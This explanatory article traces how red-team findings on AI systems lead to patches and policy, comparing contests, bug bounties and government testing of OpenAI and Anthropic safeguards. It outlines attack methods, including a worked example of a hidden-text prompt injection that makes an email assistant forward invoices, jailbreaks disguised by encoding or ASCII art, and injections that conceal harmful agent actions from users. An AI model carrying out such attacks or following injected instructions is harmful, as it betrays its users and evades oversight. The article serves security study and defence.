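# How red-team findings on AI systems become security policy, and how this compares with bug bounties

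## The terms, and the steps from a test result to a security rule

Red teaming an AI system is structured testing in which people or programs attack it, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. The practice comes from computer security, where companies hire outsiders to break into their networks before criminals do. AI red teaming has a wider scope. The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse, as well as security holes.

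A finding is a single result of such a test, showing that a particular input made a particular system do something its owner forbids on a particular date. Someone then has to check the finding, rate its severity, fix the problem and, in some cases, rewrite a rule so that the next product does not fail in the same way.

### Where findings come from

A time-limited event is a contest, hackathon or sprint with a start date, an end date and fixed targets. Continuous red teaming is adversarial testing that a developer or its contractors run all the time, by hand or automatically. A bug bounty is an offer to pay for valid reports within a stated scope, meaning the systems and types of problem the company accepts reports about.

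| | Time-limited event | Continuous red teaming | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Whoever enters or receives an invitation | Staff, contractors and attack programs | Outside researchers, sometimes only approved ones |
| Who pays | Organisers and sponsors, usually in prizes | The developer, in salaries, contracts and computing | The developer, per valid report |
| Who sees the result | Organisers, judges, the targets' developers, often the public | The developer and anyone it chooses to tell | The developer and the reporter, often under a non-disclosure agreement |
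| When testing stops | On the end date | When the developer ends the work or retires the system | When the developer closes the programme |

Real programmes do not always fit one of these columns. Some AI bounties pay as bounties do but, like contests, close after a set period. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object to AI bounties that open for only a month or two.

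A vulnerability disclosure programme has a published reporting channel and rules, like a bug bounty, but promises no payment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that its paid programme for jailbreaks that concern weapons of mass destruction is open only to researchers who are accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, while its unpaid channel for cyberattack jailbreaks takes reports from anyone. Either kind of programme may offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who test in good faith within the rules. Researchers need one because probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies.

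### Safeguards, attacks and flaws

A safeguard is a measure that stops an AI system from producing outputs or taking actions its developer forbids. Anthropic describes several layers of safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5: safety training, classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls and offline monitoring.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden requests. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the AI system reads, and the system then acts for that person and against its user. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and also uses "prompt injection" for instructions that a user types in. NIST traces many of these attacks to the fact that a language model receives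 the text it should read and the instructions it should follow through the same channel. SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, exploits the same kind of mistake.

The terms for what a finding describes overlap. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve existing reporting systems before building their own, *FLARE-AI*. Their broadest term is "flaw", which means any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An "incident" is an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean conditions that may lead to an incident, and the difference is mostly that safety engineers use the first word and security people the second. An email assistant that follows hidden instructions has a flaw from the day it ships, and if it later leaks someone's mail, the leak is an incident.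 OpenAI has a bounty for vulnerabilities and flaws and a separate encrypted form for security incidents.

"Vulnerability" also has a narrower official sense. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which numbers publicly known software vulnerabilities, ties the word to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many reports of biased models fall outside that definition, so Cattell and colleagues also proposed "flaw", but measured it against the model's stated intent and scope.

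Each definition depends on a policy or a statement of purpose that somebody wrote. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition in which a vulnerability allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Whoever sets the policy therefore strongly influences which test results count. A finding can also reveal behaviour that everyone agrees is bad but that no rule yet forbids.

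### From discovery to a changed rule

Spring and colleagues divide the management of software vulnerabilities into discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response, but an AI finding is easier to follow in smaller steps.

In discovery, a tester sees the system fail and writes down how. In reproduction, someone at the company repeats the attack under the same conditions. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to remedy a flaw they need the model, its version, the channel through which the tester reached it and the location, yet most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The company then sorts the findings, which security teams call triage. It removes duplicates, because ten people may report one weakness in ten wordings, rates each finding's severity and assigns it to an owner, the team with the power to change whatever failed.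 The owner makes a fix, and somebody retests the system. The last step, which many findings never reach, is changing a security rule.

The steps can repeat. The CERT Coordination Center, in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes a loop in which people keep asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Inviting reports does little good without such a process for handling them. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, cites a British government warning that developers without mature security management might mishandle the reports they invite.

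A company that says it has acted on a finding may mean any of three things. It may have patched one system. It may have changed its internal policy, such as its severity scale, launch conditions or testing procedures, which then binds products that nobody has attacked yet. Or the finding may have changed external policy, such as the disclosure terms and bounty scope that outsiders work under, a standard, government guidance or a law. A clean retest is evidence only of a patch. Evidence that the finding changed policy requires a rule that was changed afterwards and some reason to think the finding caused the change.

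A finding can also skip the usual steps and change external policy while its severity is still in dispute. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) described how reports of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reached US officials within days of the model's launch. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and the Commerce Department issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from the model. The company then cut off all public access. Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially narrow and not universal.

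### Why AI findings fit this process badly

The process assumes that a system either has a hole or does not, but Cattell and colleagues argue that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. For a spam filter, they explain, a report that one junk email got through is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may change little, but a report of an easy recipe for getting any email through is valuable. At the other extreme, a developer will not tolerate some outputs even once. Someone has to judge case by case where a failure falls on that range. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that such weaknesses are often hard to identify precisely but can still be easy to exploit.

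*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed as an open question what the equivalent of "patching" is for AI systems, and there is still no tidy answer. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the weakness harder to exploit but leaves it in place. A new filter in front of a model is a mitigation. Retraining comes closer to a fix, but engineers can't point to a line of code that used to be wrong. Attackers can also change the form of a request and keep its meaning. In one attack NIST cites, the attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers even though it censors the plain word. While an administrator can look up whether version 2.2.31 of a web server has a known hole, Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model usually cannot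 see which version they are talking to, and can no longer reproduce a problem once the company has repaired the model.

One attack may also work on several companies' models. Software security has a similar problem when a shared protocol is flawed, because every product that implements the protocol inherits the flaw. Spring and colleagues explain that if there is no secure way to use the protocol, the protocol itself gets a single number under the CVE rules, which makes clear that its designers must repair it. A jailbreak that works across vendors has no single designer who can fix it. The person who found it must notify each company separately, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A weakness in a general-purpose model can also spread to the many applications that other firms have built on it.

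Severity also depends on what the model is able to do and when the flaw is found. A model that follows a hidden instruction does little damage if it can only display text, and a great deal if it can move money. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks that adds up scores on four axes: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The levels run from 0 to 4, and a zero on the first axis ends the scoring. The company gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a security hole in widely used software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the hole, the rating would have been serious. Today it would be zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model does the same thing.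 Publishing the scale at least lets outsiders dispute a rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers mostly grade findings against their own undisclosed criteria, so a jailbreak rated top-severity at one company may be rated minor at another.

### The arithmetic of reproducing and retesting

Because an attack on an AI system works some of the time, both reproduction and retesting are exercises in estimating a rate. Suppose an attack succeeds in five of ten tries. The best single guess is 50%, but ten tries pin the true rate down poorly. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this situation, gives the range of rates that fit the result. For an observed share p in n tries, its two ends are

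(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here p = 0.5 and n = 10, which gives 0.5 ± 0.263, or about 24% to 76%. Fifty successes in a hundred tries would narrow that to about 40% to 60%.

Retesting after a fix poses the opposite problem, since the hoped-for number of successes is zero. If the attack still works at a rate r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce n failures in a row at least 5% of the time is r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small. By this measure, after ten retests with no successes, the rate could still be as high as about 26% (3/n gives 30%). After a hundred, it could be as high as 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes three hundred. Even a fix that only cut the rate from 50% to 5% would produce no successes in ten retests about 60% of the time.

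Both formulas assume that tries are independent and succeed at a constant rate, so an unannounced model update partway through testing makes their results unreliable. The results also apply only to the inputs tested. A reporter who tried two hundred wordings and submitted the one that succeeded most often has probably overstated its success rate, which is a good reason for the company to estimate the rate from its own tries alone.

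### An invented finding, followed through

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a user's email, summarises it and can send replies. A tester emails a lunch invitation to a test mailbox. Below the invitation, the tester has hidden an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest invoice and forward it to an outside address. The tester then asks the assistant to summarise the new mail. In five of ten tries, the assistant also forwards the invoice.

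An engineer at the company sets up a fresh mailbox on the same version and repeats the attack forty times. It works eighteen times, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 60%. The queue already holds a report about hidden text in calendar invitations. The new report is a duplicate if the company counts underlying causes, but not if it counts the routes by which the text enters. Blocking one route leaves the other open, so the company keeps both reports and links them.

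It rates the finding as high because the assistant can send mail without asking and the attacker needs only the victim's address. (Anthropic's scale would help little here, since it measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's skill, and this attacker gains the ability to read someone's mail.) Two teams could own the problem. The model team could train the model to ignore such instructions, but that would take months. The mail team can change the product this week, so it becomes the owner, and the model team receives a copy of the finding. If the company rents its model from another developer, it should tell that developer too.

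The mail team writes a filter that strips invisible text. The original message then fails in all 300 retests, which puts its success rate below about 1%. Then somebody rewrites the instruction as a visible note from the IT department, and it works in six of a hundred tries. At that rate, an attacker who wrote to a thousand users would collect about sixty invoices if they all asked for a summary. The team then also requires the assistant to ask the user before it sends anything to an address the user has never written to. The model still follows injected instructions as often as before, but the user can now stop such an email from being sent.

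So far the company has patched one product. Its internal policy changes if it then requires the same confirmation in every assistant that reads outside content, and requires a set of injection tests before launch. External policy changes if the company adds injected instructions to its bounty scope, or if a standards body adds the confirmation step to its guidance.

If the finding had come from a contest, it would have arrived with hundreds of others, many of them using the same trick, and the target might have been a frozen copy of the assistant that customers no longer use. Judges would already have decided whether the attack worked. The organisers could also say how many entrants found it and after how many attempts, which a single report cannot show. But the contestant may well no longer be involved when there is a fix to test.

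A standing team would have the logs and the exact version of the system. It might also have an unreleased build, which would let it catch the problem before customers encountered it. It could rerun the attack on every later release. The company would decide whether to disclose the finding to anyone outside.

A bounty hunter works on the live product and can submit a report at any time. The company first checks that the report is in scope. Its later rulings, including those on duplicates and severity, all affect the hunter's pay. If the programme requires an attack to succeed at least half the time, as OpenAI's does, a measured success rate of 45% with an interval that reaches 60% is likely to cause a dispute. The hunter cannot see which version the company tested or what it changed afterwards. A non-disclosure agreement may also prevent the hunter from warning other companies whose assistants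 are vulnerable to the same attack.

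## Open hacking events and prize contests

Twitter held one of the first public contests to find harm in an AI system in the summer of 2021. The company released the code for the model it used to crop users' pictures and offered prizes of $500 to $3,500 for evidence of bias. The winning entry showed that the model was biased toward faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Twitter had already largely stopped cropping pictures automatically, so the finding could change little. Others copied the format, and in January 2024 the US Defense Department opened a bias bounty for language models.

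The first mass hacking event for chatbots took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House supported the event, in which more than 2,200 people took turns attacking language models from eight companies. They scored points for the failures they produced in a short session. A year later, the organisers asked participants for written arguments instead.

### Flaw reports at DEF CON 32

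*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the August 2024 event, where 495 participants filed 200 reports in two days. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate filter for harmful requests and replies. A report had to show that the model behaved outside the intent and scope stated in its documentation, which is how Cattell and colleagues had defined a flaw. The organisers deliberately put unachievable claims in the documentation so that participants would have plenty to challenge. An on-site panel from OLMo's safety programme judged whether each problem mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

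The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. Many hackers were used to proving a security flaw by exploiting it once, so they submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful reply. The panel gave little weight to one bad reply and wanted evidence that a whole class of requests produced them.

The panel changed its rules twice during the event. It first added a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt, below the $500 prize for a systematic failure. It then received so many jailbreaks that it stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. The original rule and the second change both frustrated one participant, a security engineer. After several talks with the panel, he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus. His total was $2,350, nearly a third of the $7,400 the organisers paid out from a $10,000 pool. McGregor and colleagues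 believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend some recognition for single failures, with limits so that nobody can mass-produce them.

While reading reports, the panel also discovered that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than expected. The panel had expected a guaranteed refusal whenever the filter caught a harmful request, but the filter instead prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. Participants could not see this. Many of their reports therefore partly described how WildGuard and OLMo were connected, and might not hold for a product that connected them differently.

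The panel also had to decide what counted as harmful, which sometimes depended on why a user wanted the information or on the law and customs of the user's country. It could consult legal experts, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that it managed these decisions partly because the hackers' reports were so similar. They advise developers to prohibit any supported use whose flaws they cannot judge.

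The software logged every prompt and reply, which settled some disputes because participants could not submit the model's failures and leave out its successes. Spot checks still found several reports whose claims did not match their data.

The clearest change came from a participant with a background in policy research, who noticed that OLMo's model card (the public document describing a model's purpose and limits) could be read as supporting legal advice. The participant showed the model giving such advice, some of it wrong or made up, and the panel rewrote the card to exclude that use. This change to a published rule was modest, because the institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation that participants had not received.

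### Anthropic's classifier contests

Anthropic ran contests at two stages in the development of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. A language model generates training examples for the filters from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an invitation-only contest on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

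Anthropic ran the contest with the bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 people from 800 applications and counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if a grading model, using a list of key details, scored it at least half as high as an unguarded model's average answer. Participants knew the system's architecture, and for most of the contest they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

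None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter test, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. One report had appeared to succeed completely, but Anthropic traced the result to an error in how it had deployed the system, which let contestants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier had worked correctly, so it was up to the people who ran the deployment to fix the error.

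The highest-scoring contestants mostly succeeded by exploiting weaknesses in the grader. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others elicited very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest component, which here was the evaluation. That is good news about the classifiers, but it also means that some of the $95,000 in payouts went to answers of little use to someone making a weapon.

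The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" of red teaming comes from the low end of Anthropic's estimate, which was 4,720 hours with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic derived the estimate from usage logs and calibrated it against the hours that contestants reported, which may have been too high.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds, changed how it varied the training examples and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The new version covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the contestants had attacked only the prototype.

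Anthropic put the new system online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged anyone to get it to answer eight questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that shares its main title with the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its chart gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the true number of participants may be higher. The challenge had no prizes until 5 February, when the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

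Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal and another borderline, partly because the author of the borderline one had to feed in pieces of the last answer. It judged the other two not universal, but paid the four entrants a total of $55,000. The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if rerun.

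Testers found a universal jailbreak for the redesigned system but not for the prototype, though the numbers are too small to show that the redesign gave up robustness for convenience. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of seeing none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%. The two tests also used different questions, and public entrants had an automated grader to tell them whether an answer was good enough.

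Anthropic argues that the public challenge was easier than a real attack. The grader told participants whether their answers succeeded, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in production it could watch for users who kept triggering them and patch the weakness. The point about the grader is convincing, but the point about patching depends on how quickly Anthropic would notice and respond, which the challenge did not test.

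Simon Willison, who blogs about software, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. The first contest did pay for partial success, which addresses part of his objection. Sharma and colleagues also explain that a non-expert building a weapon needs reliable help with most of the steps. That reasoning fits weapons that take many difficult steps to build, but it would not fit a harm for which one answer is enough.

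Contests were only part of the testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne for supporting the red teaming of a successor system, and British and American government institutes for attacking versions of it.

### The UK AISI and Gray Swan challenge

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena, an online platform where contestants attack many developers' models under the same rules. Its largest challenge of 2025 ran from 8 March to 6 April. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers added money. Gray Swan (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful breaks across 22 models, with $171,800 in prizes.

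The targets were agents, which are models that can use tools, though the tools in this contest were simulated. One agent played a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's file. The organisers released 44 target behaviours of this kind in four weekly waves. Contestants could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read, and they did not know which company's model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled first, and AISI reviewed appeals by hand. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later drew on this judging for a set of principles.

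The break rate is 62,000 ÷ 1,800,000, or about 3.4% per attempt, which is roughly one chat in 29. (Gray Swan's counts for individual models add up to 62,137 breaks in 1,797,957 chats, nearly 3.5%.) The total mixes beginners' first guesses with polished attacks that experts used repeatedly, so the chance of success varied widely between attempts. If attempts were instead independent and equally likely to succeed, a contestant would have even odds of at least one break after 20 attempts and a 97% chance after 100.

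Rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Seven models were anonymous in the public results at their developers' request. The sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks to build their own tests, so they could learn more from the contest than the public could.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the later paper on the challenge, reports almost 2,000 participants. Its researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single query caused a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten queries most models came close to 100%. The agents were much the same as those behind the 3.4% figure. The rates are higher because the researchers started with attacks that had already worked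 at least once, as a well-informed attacker would.

The paper also tests how well attacks transfer, by trying attacks that broke one model on the others. Attacks on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Some prompts could be reused for a new purpose with hardly any rewriting, and a single template got three of Google's Gemini models to break the rules for 45% to 58% of behaviours. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the Arena's results, Andy Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

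### Prompt-injection contests and the relaunched Arena

Gray Swan then ran a contest on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. In nearly every scenario, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and show no sign of it in its final reply. For example, an attacker might get an email assistant to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios a program checked what the agent had done and a language model checked what the user would see.

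Contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission, so comparing two contests requires checking which rate the organisers of each report. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues measured the uneven transfer of attacks between models that the earlier challenge had found. They replayed 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks in their sample that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Companies with weak models therefore have the most to learn from attacks on other companies' strong ones. This time, however, Gray Swan gave each participating developer only the attacks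 on its own models and on models with openly published weights. The full data went to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This arrangement protects developers from one another, but it can also prevent them from seeing the attacks they most need to see.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains what the government wants from such contests. Fixed test sets become outdated because attackers adapt to the defences they face, so contests have people adapt their attacks against real models. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own security measurements and advise on the design of later contests.

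On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena and opened a larger contest on indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor the $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios come out each week until 2 November. The rules require a human participant to direct each agent under test. Anyone caught ignoring an agent that does things it should not is barred from this contest and future ones. Gray Swan also monitors the agents for signs that one has escaped its test environment.

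Other organisers have run contests between programs instead of people. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an open contest held in March and April 2026 in which entrants submitted 21 programs to attack and 20 to defend. The scoring rounds alone included 18,422 battles between them. Attack programs can try far more combinations than a person could, but a contest between programs shows less about what a patient human would think of.

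Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that models have become much more robust since the first Arena contest in September 2024. He says contestants at the time broke some Chinese open models within minutes and usually broke even the best-defended models within about a day. Attacks on agents now take more technical skill, he says, so fewer people are both able and willing to do this work. The Arena's online community of about 15,000 has not shrunk, but he says it would have without a lot of effort from the company. He also thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still become fairly competent without years of experience. The relaunched site offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* page presents the new contest as a search for the next generation of red teamers.

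The contest records give some support to his claim about stronger models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same stored attacks on two generations of Google's model, and the success rate fell from 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Contestants had developed some of those attacks against the older model, so the comparison favours the newer one. The evidence for a smaller pool of testers is weaker. Turnout fell from almost 2,000 in spring 2025 to 464 in the next prompt-injection contest, but the prize money also fell, and was about $86 per participant in both contests. Gray Swan also sells red teaming, so it stands to gain if customers believe that good testers are scarce.

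### What a count of breaks leaves out

Contest entrants are self-selected, and a few of them produce many of the successful attacks. In the spring 2025 challenge, the top ten contestants won 31% of the prize money and produced at least 14% of the breaks. A model may therefore do well in a contest partly because of who happened to enter. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled people had an outsized influence on their results, but they note that contestants saw a randomly assigned alias for each model, that most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and that the number of attackers did not correlate with the success rate. This is a fair defence of the ranking of models, but it doesn't show how any of them would fare against people who never enter contests, such as criminals who can earn more by keeping an attack secret.

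Prizes also shape what contestants look for. In the Arena's first contest, the *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, the goal was to break as many models as possible as quickly as possible. The top five contestants in the spring 2025 challenge tied at 924 "unique breaks" and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 44 behaviours times 21 models, these five had probably broken nearly everything the leaderboard could count. They had little reason to look for more unusual attacks.

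Organisers have tried to correct for this. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a $10,000 contest to attack an email assistant, with bonus points for levels few teams had solved. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* page lists four $250 prizes at a small event at DEF CON in 2025 for attacks that impressed the judges, with no reward for speed. Such rules encourage contestants to work on neglected areas, but only those the organisers thought to include.

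The environments are simulated, and in some ways they favour the attacker. In the prompt-injection contest, entrants saw the whole conversation before they wrote the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the extra filters that some of them normally run around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. The attack success rate was 2.5% in coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, and 4.8% in tool-use scenarios, which had simulated parts. They suggest that realism may explain the gap, and they plan to use more real transcripts. A developer who receives one of these attacks still has to find out whether it works on the product customers use.

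An attack that succeeded in the contest may not work again, even in the same environment. Gray Swan tested each attack only once per model during the contest because there were so many. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran a sample of the attacks on the models those attacks had originally broken, many failed. They say that running each attack several times would give more stable results.

Finally, counting breaks overstates the number of distinct flaws. The spring 2025 challenge had 62,000 breaks across 968 combinations of 22 models and 44 behaviours, or about 64 for each combination, and many of those must exploit the same weakness. In the later contest, Gray Swan removed duplicates only when two attacks on the same model and behaviour were identical to the character, so changing a comma made a new attack. The largest group of near-copies consisted of 63 successful submissions from one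 contestant, which all presented the exchange as a simulation and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Although these submissions shared one idea, each developer whose model was vulnerable has to make its own repair.

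## Red-team findings traced to the changes they caused

Contest organisers publish attacks, but developers rarely explain how they later repaired their models. For a few findings from other kinds of testing, the public record also covers the changes. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that two government institutes, the American CAISI and the British AISI, had found in their systems, and the changes that followed. In the summer of 2026 several tests of models' hacking skills got out of control and affected outside organisations. Both companies then published many of the rules they had adopted in response.

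### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a joint project with CAISI on the product in July 2025. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the architecture, and the team later attacked the released version.

CAISI's testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking (prompt injection aimed at an agent), and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported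 the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

Someone triaging the two vulnerabilities separately would probably have rated both as minor. CAISI's testers kept working on them, which a bounty hunter has less reason to do when a bug looks worthless. The finished attack might also have fallen just short of OpenAI's 50% threshold for bounty reports.

A fix this fast probably repaired ordinary code, which would leave the model about as easy to hijack as before. OpenAI's post doesn't confirm or rule this out, and it omits the number of attempts behind the 50% figure and the result of any retest.

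NIST, which houses CAISI, confirms that the companies made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST and OpenAI therefore both report a fix, and only OpenAI describes it. Their accounts support the conclusion that OpenAI quickly patched one product, but neither shows that it also changed a rule that would apply to its next agent.

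### Biological safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and met OpenAI's staff about once a week.

OpenAI gave AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off individual protections so they could test the others separately. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and AISI attacked it again.

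AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports with OpenAI. OpenAI says that some led it to change the product's code, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. For instance, AISI found product settings under which harmful content could pass in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected them. OpenAI also collected the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found and tested later versions of its monitors against them. Unlike a single patch, a stored set of attacks can reveal when the same weakness returns in a later version. This testing would amount to internal policy if OpenAI required new versions to pass before release, but the company mentions no such requirement.

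According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and developing one would set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that it would probably detect a malicious user through its monitoring and eventually ban them.

That conclusion is plausible, but AISI's tests did not establish it, because OpenAI had turned off account bans so that the testers could work. AISI could still find universal attacks at the end of the period. The protection therefore depends partly on how quickly OpenAI bans users and how easily banned users can open new accounts.

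UK AISI welcomed the two companies' posts on the day they appeared. It says this work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

### Changes to Anthropic's classifiers

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the filters that contestants had attacked in the company's own contests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes tested several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued testing afterwards. The post links types of findings to the types of changes they led to.

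| What the government testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections that got past early classifiers | Patched them |
| A universal jailbreak that concealed harmful exchanges from the detectors | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Requests disguised by encoding or substitution | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to these particular defences | Made targeted changes to the filters |
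| An automated method that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards when it published the post |

The restructuring is the most substantial change in either company's 2025 post. Anthropic chose it over blocking only the one jailbreak because it judged that the design left room for others like it. The post does not describe the new structure or give success rates from before and after, so readers cannot verify the improvement.

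Comparing these tests with bug bounties, Anthropic says that public bounty programmes bring in many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while specialist teams can find complex attacks that require deep technical knowledge. The specialists also had far more help. Anthropic gave them unprotected versions of the models, documents listing known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores, and was in touch with them every day at critical times. Some of the difference that Anthropic attributes to expertise may therefore come from access. A fair comparison would give a few experienced bounty hunters the same material.

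### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

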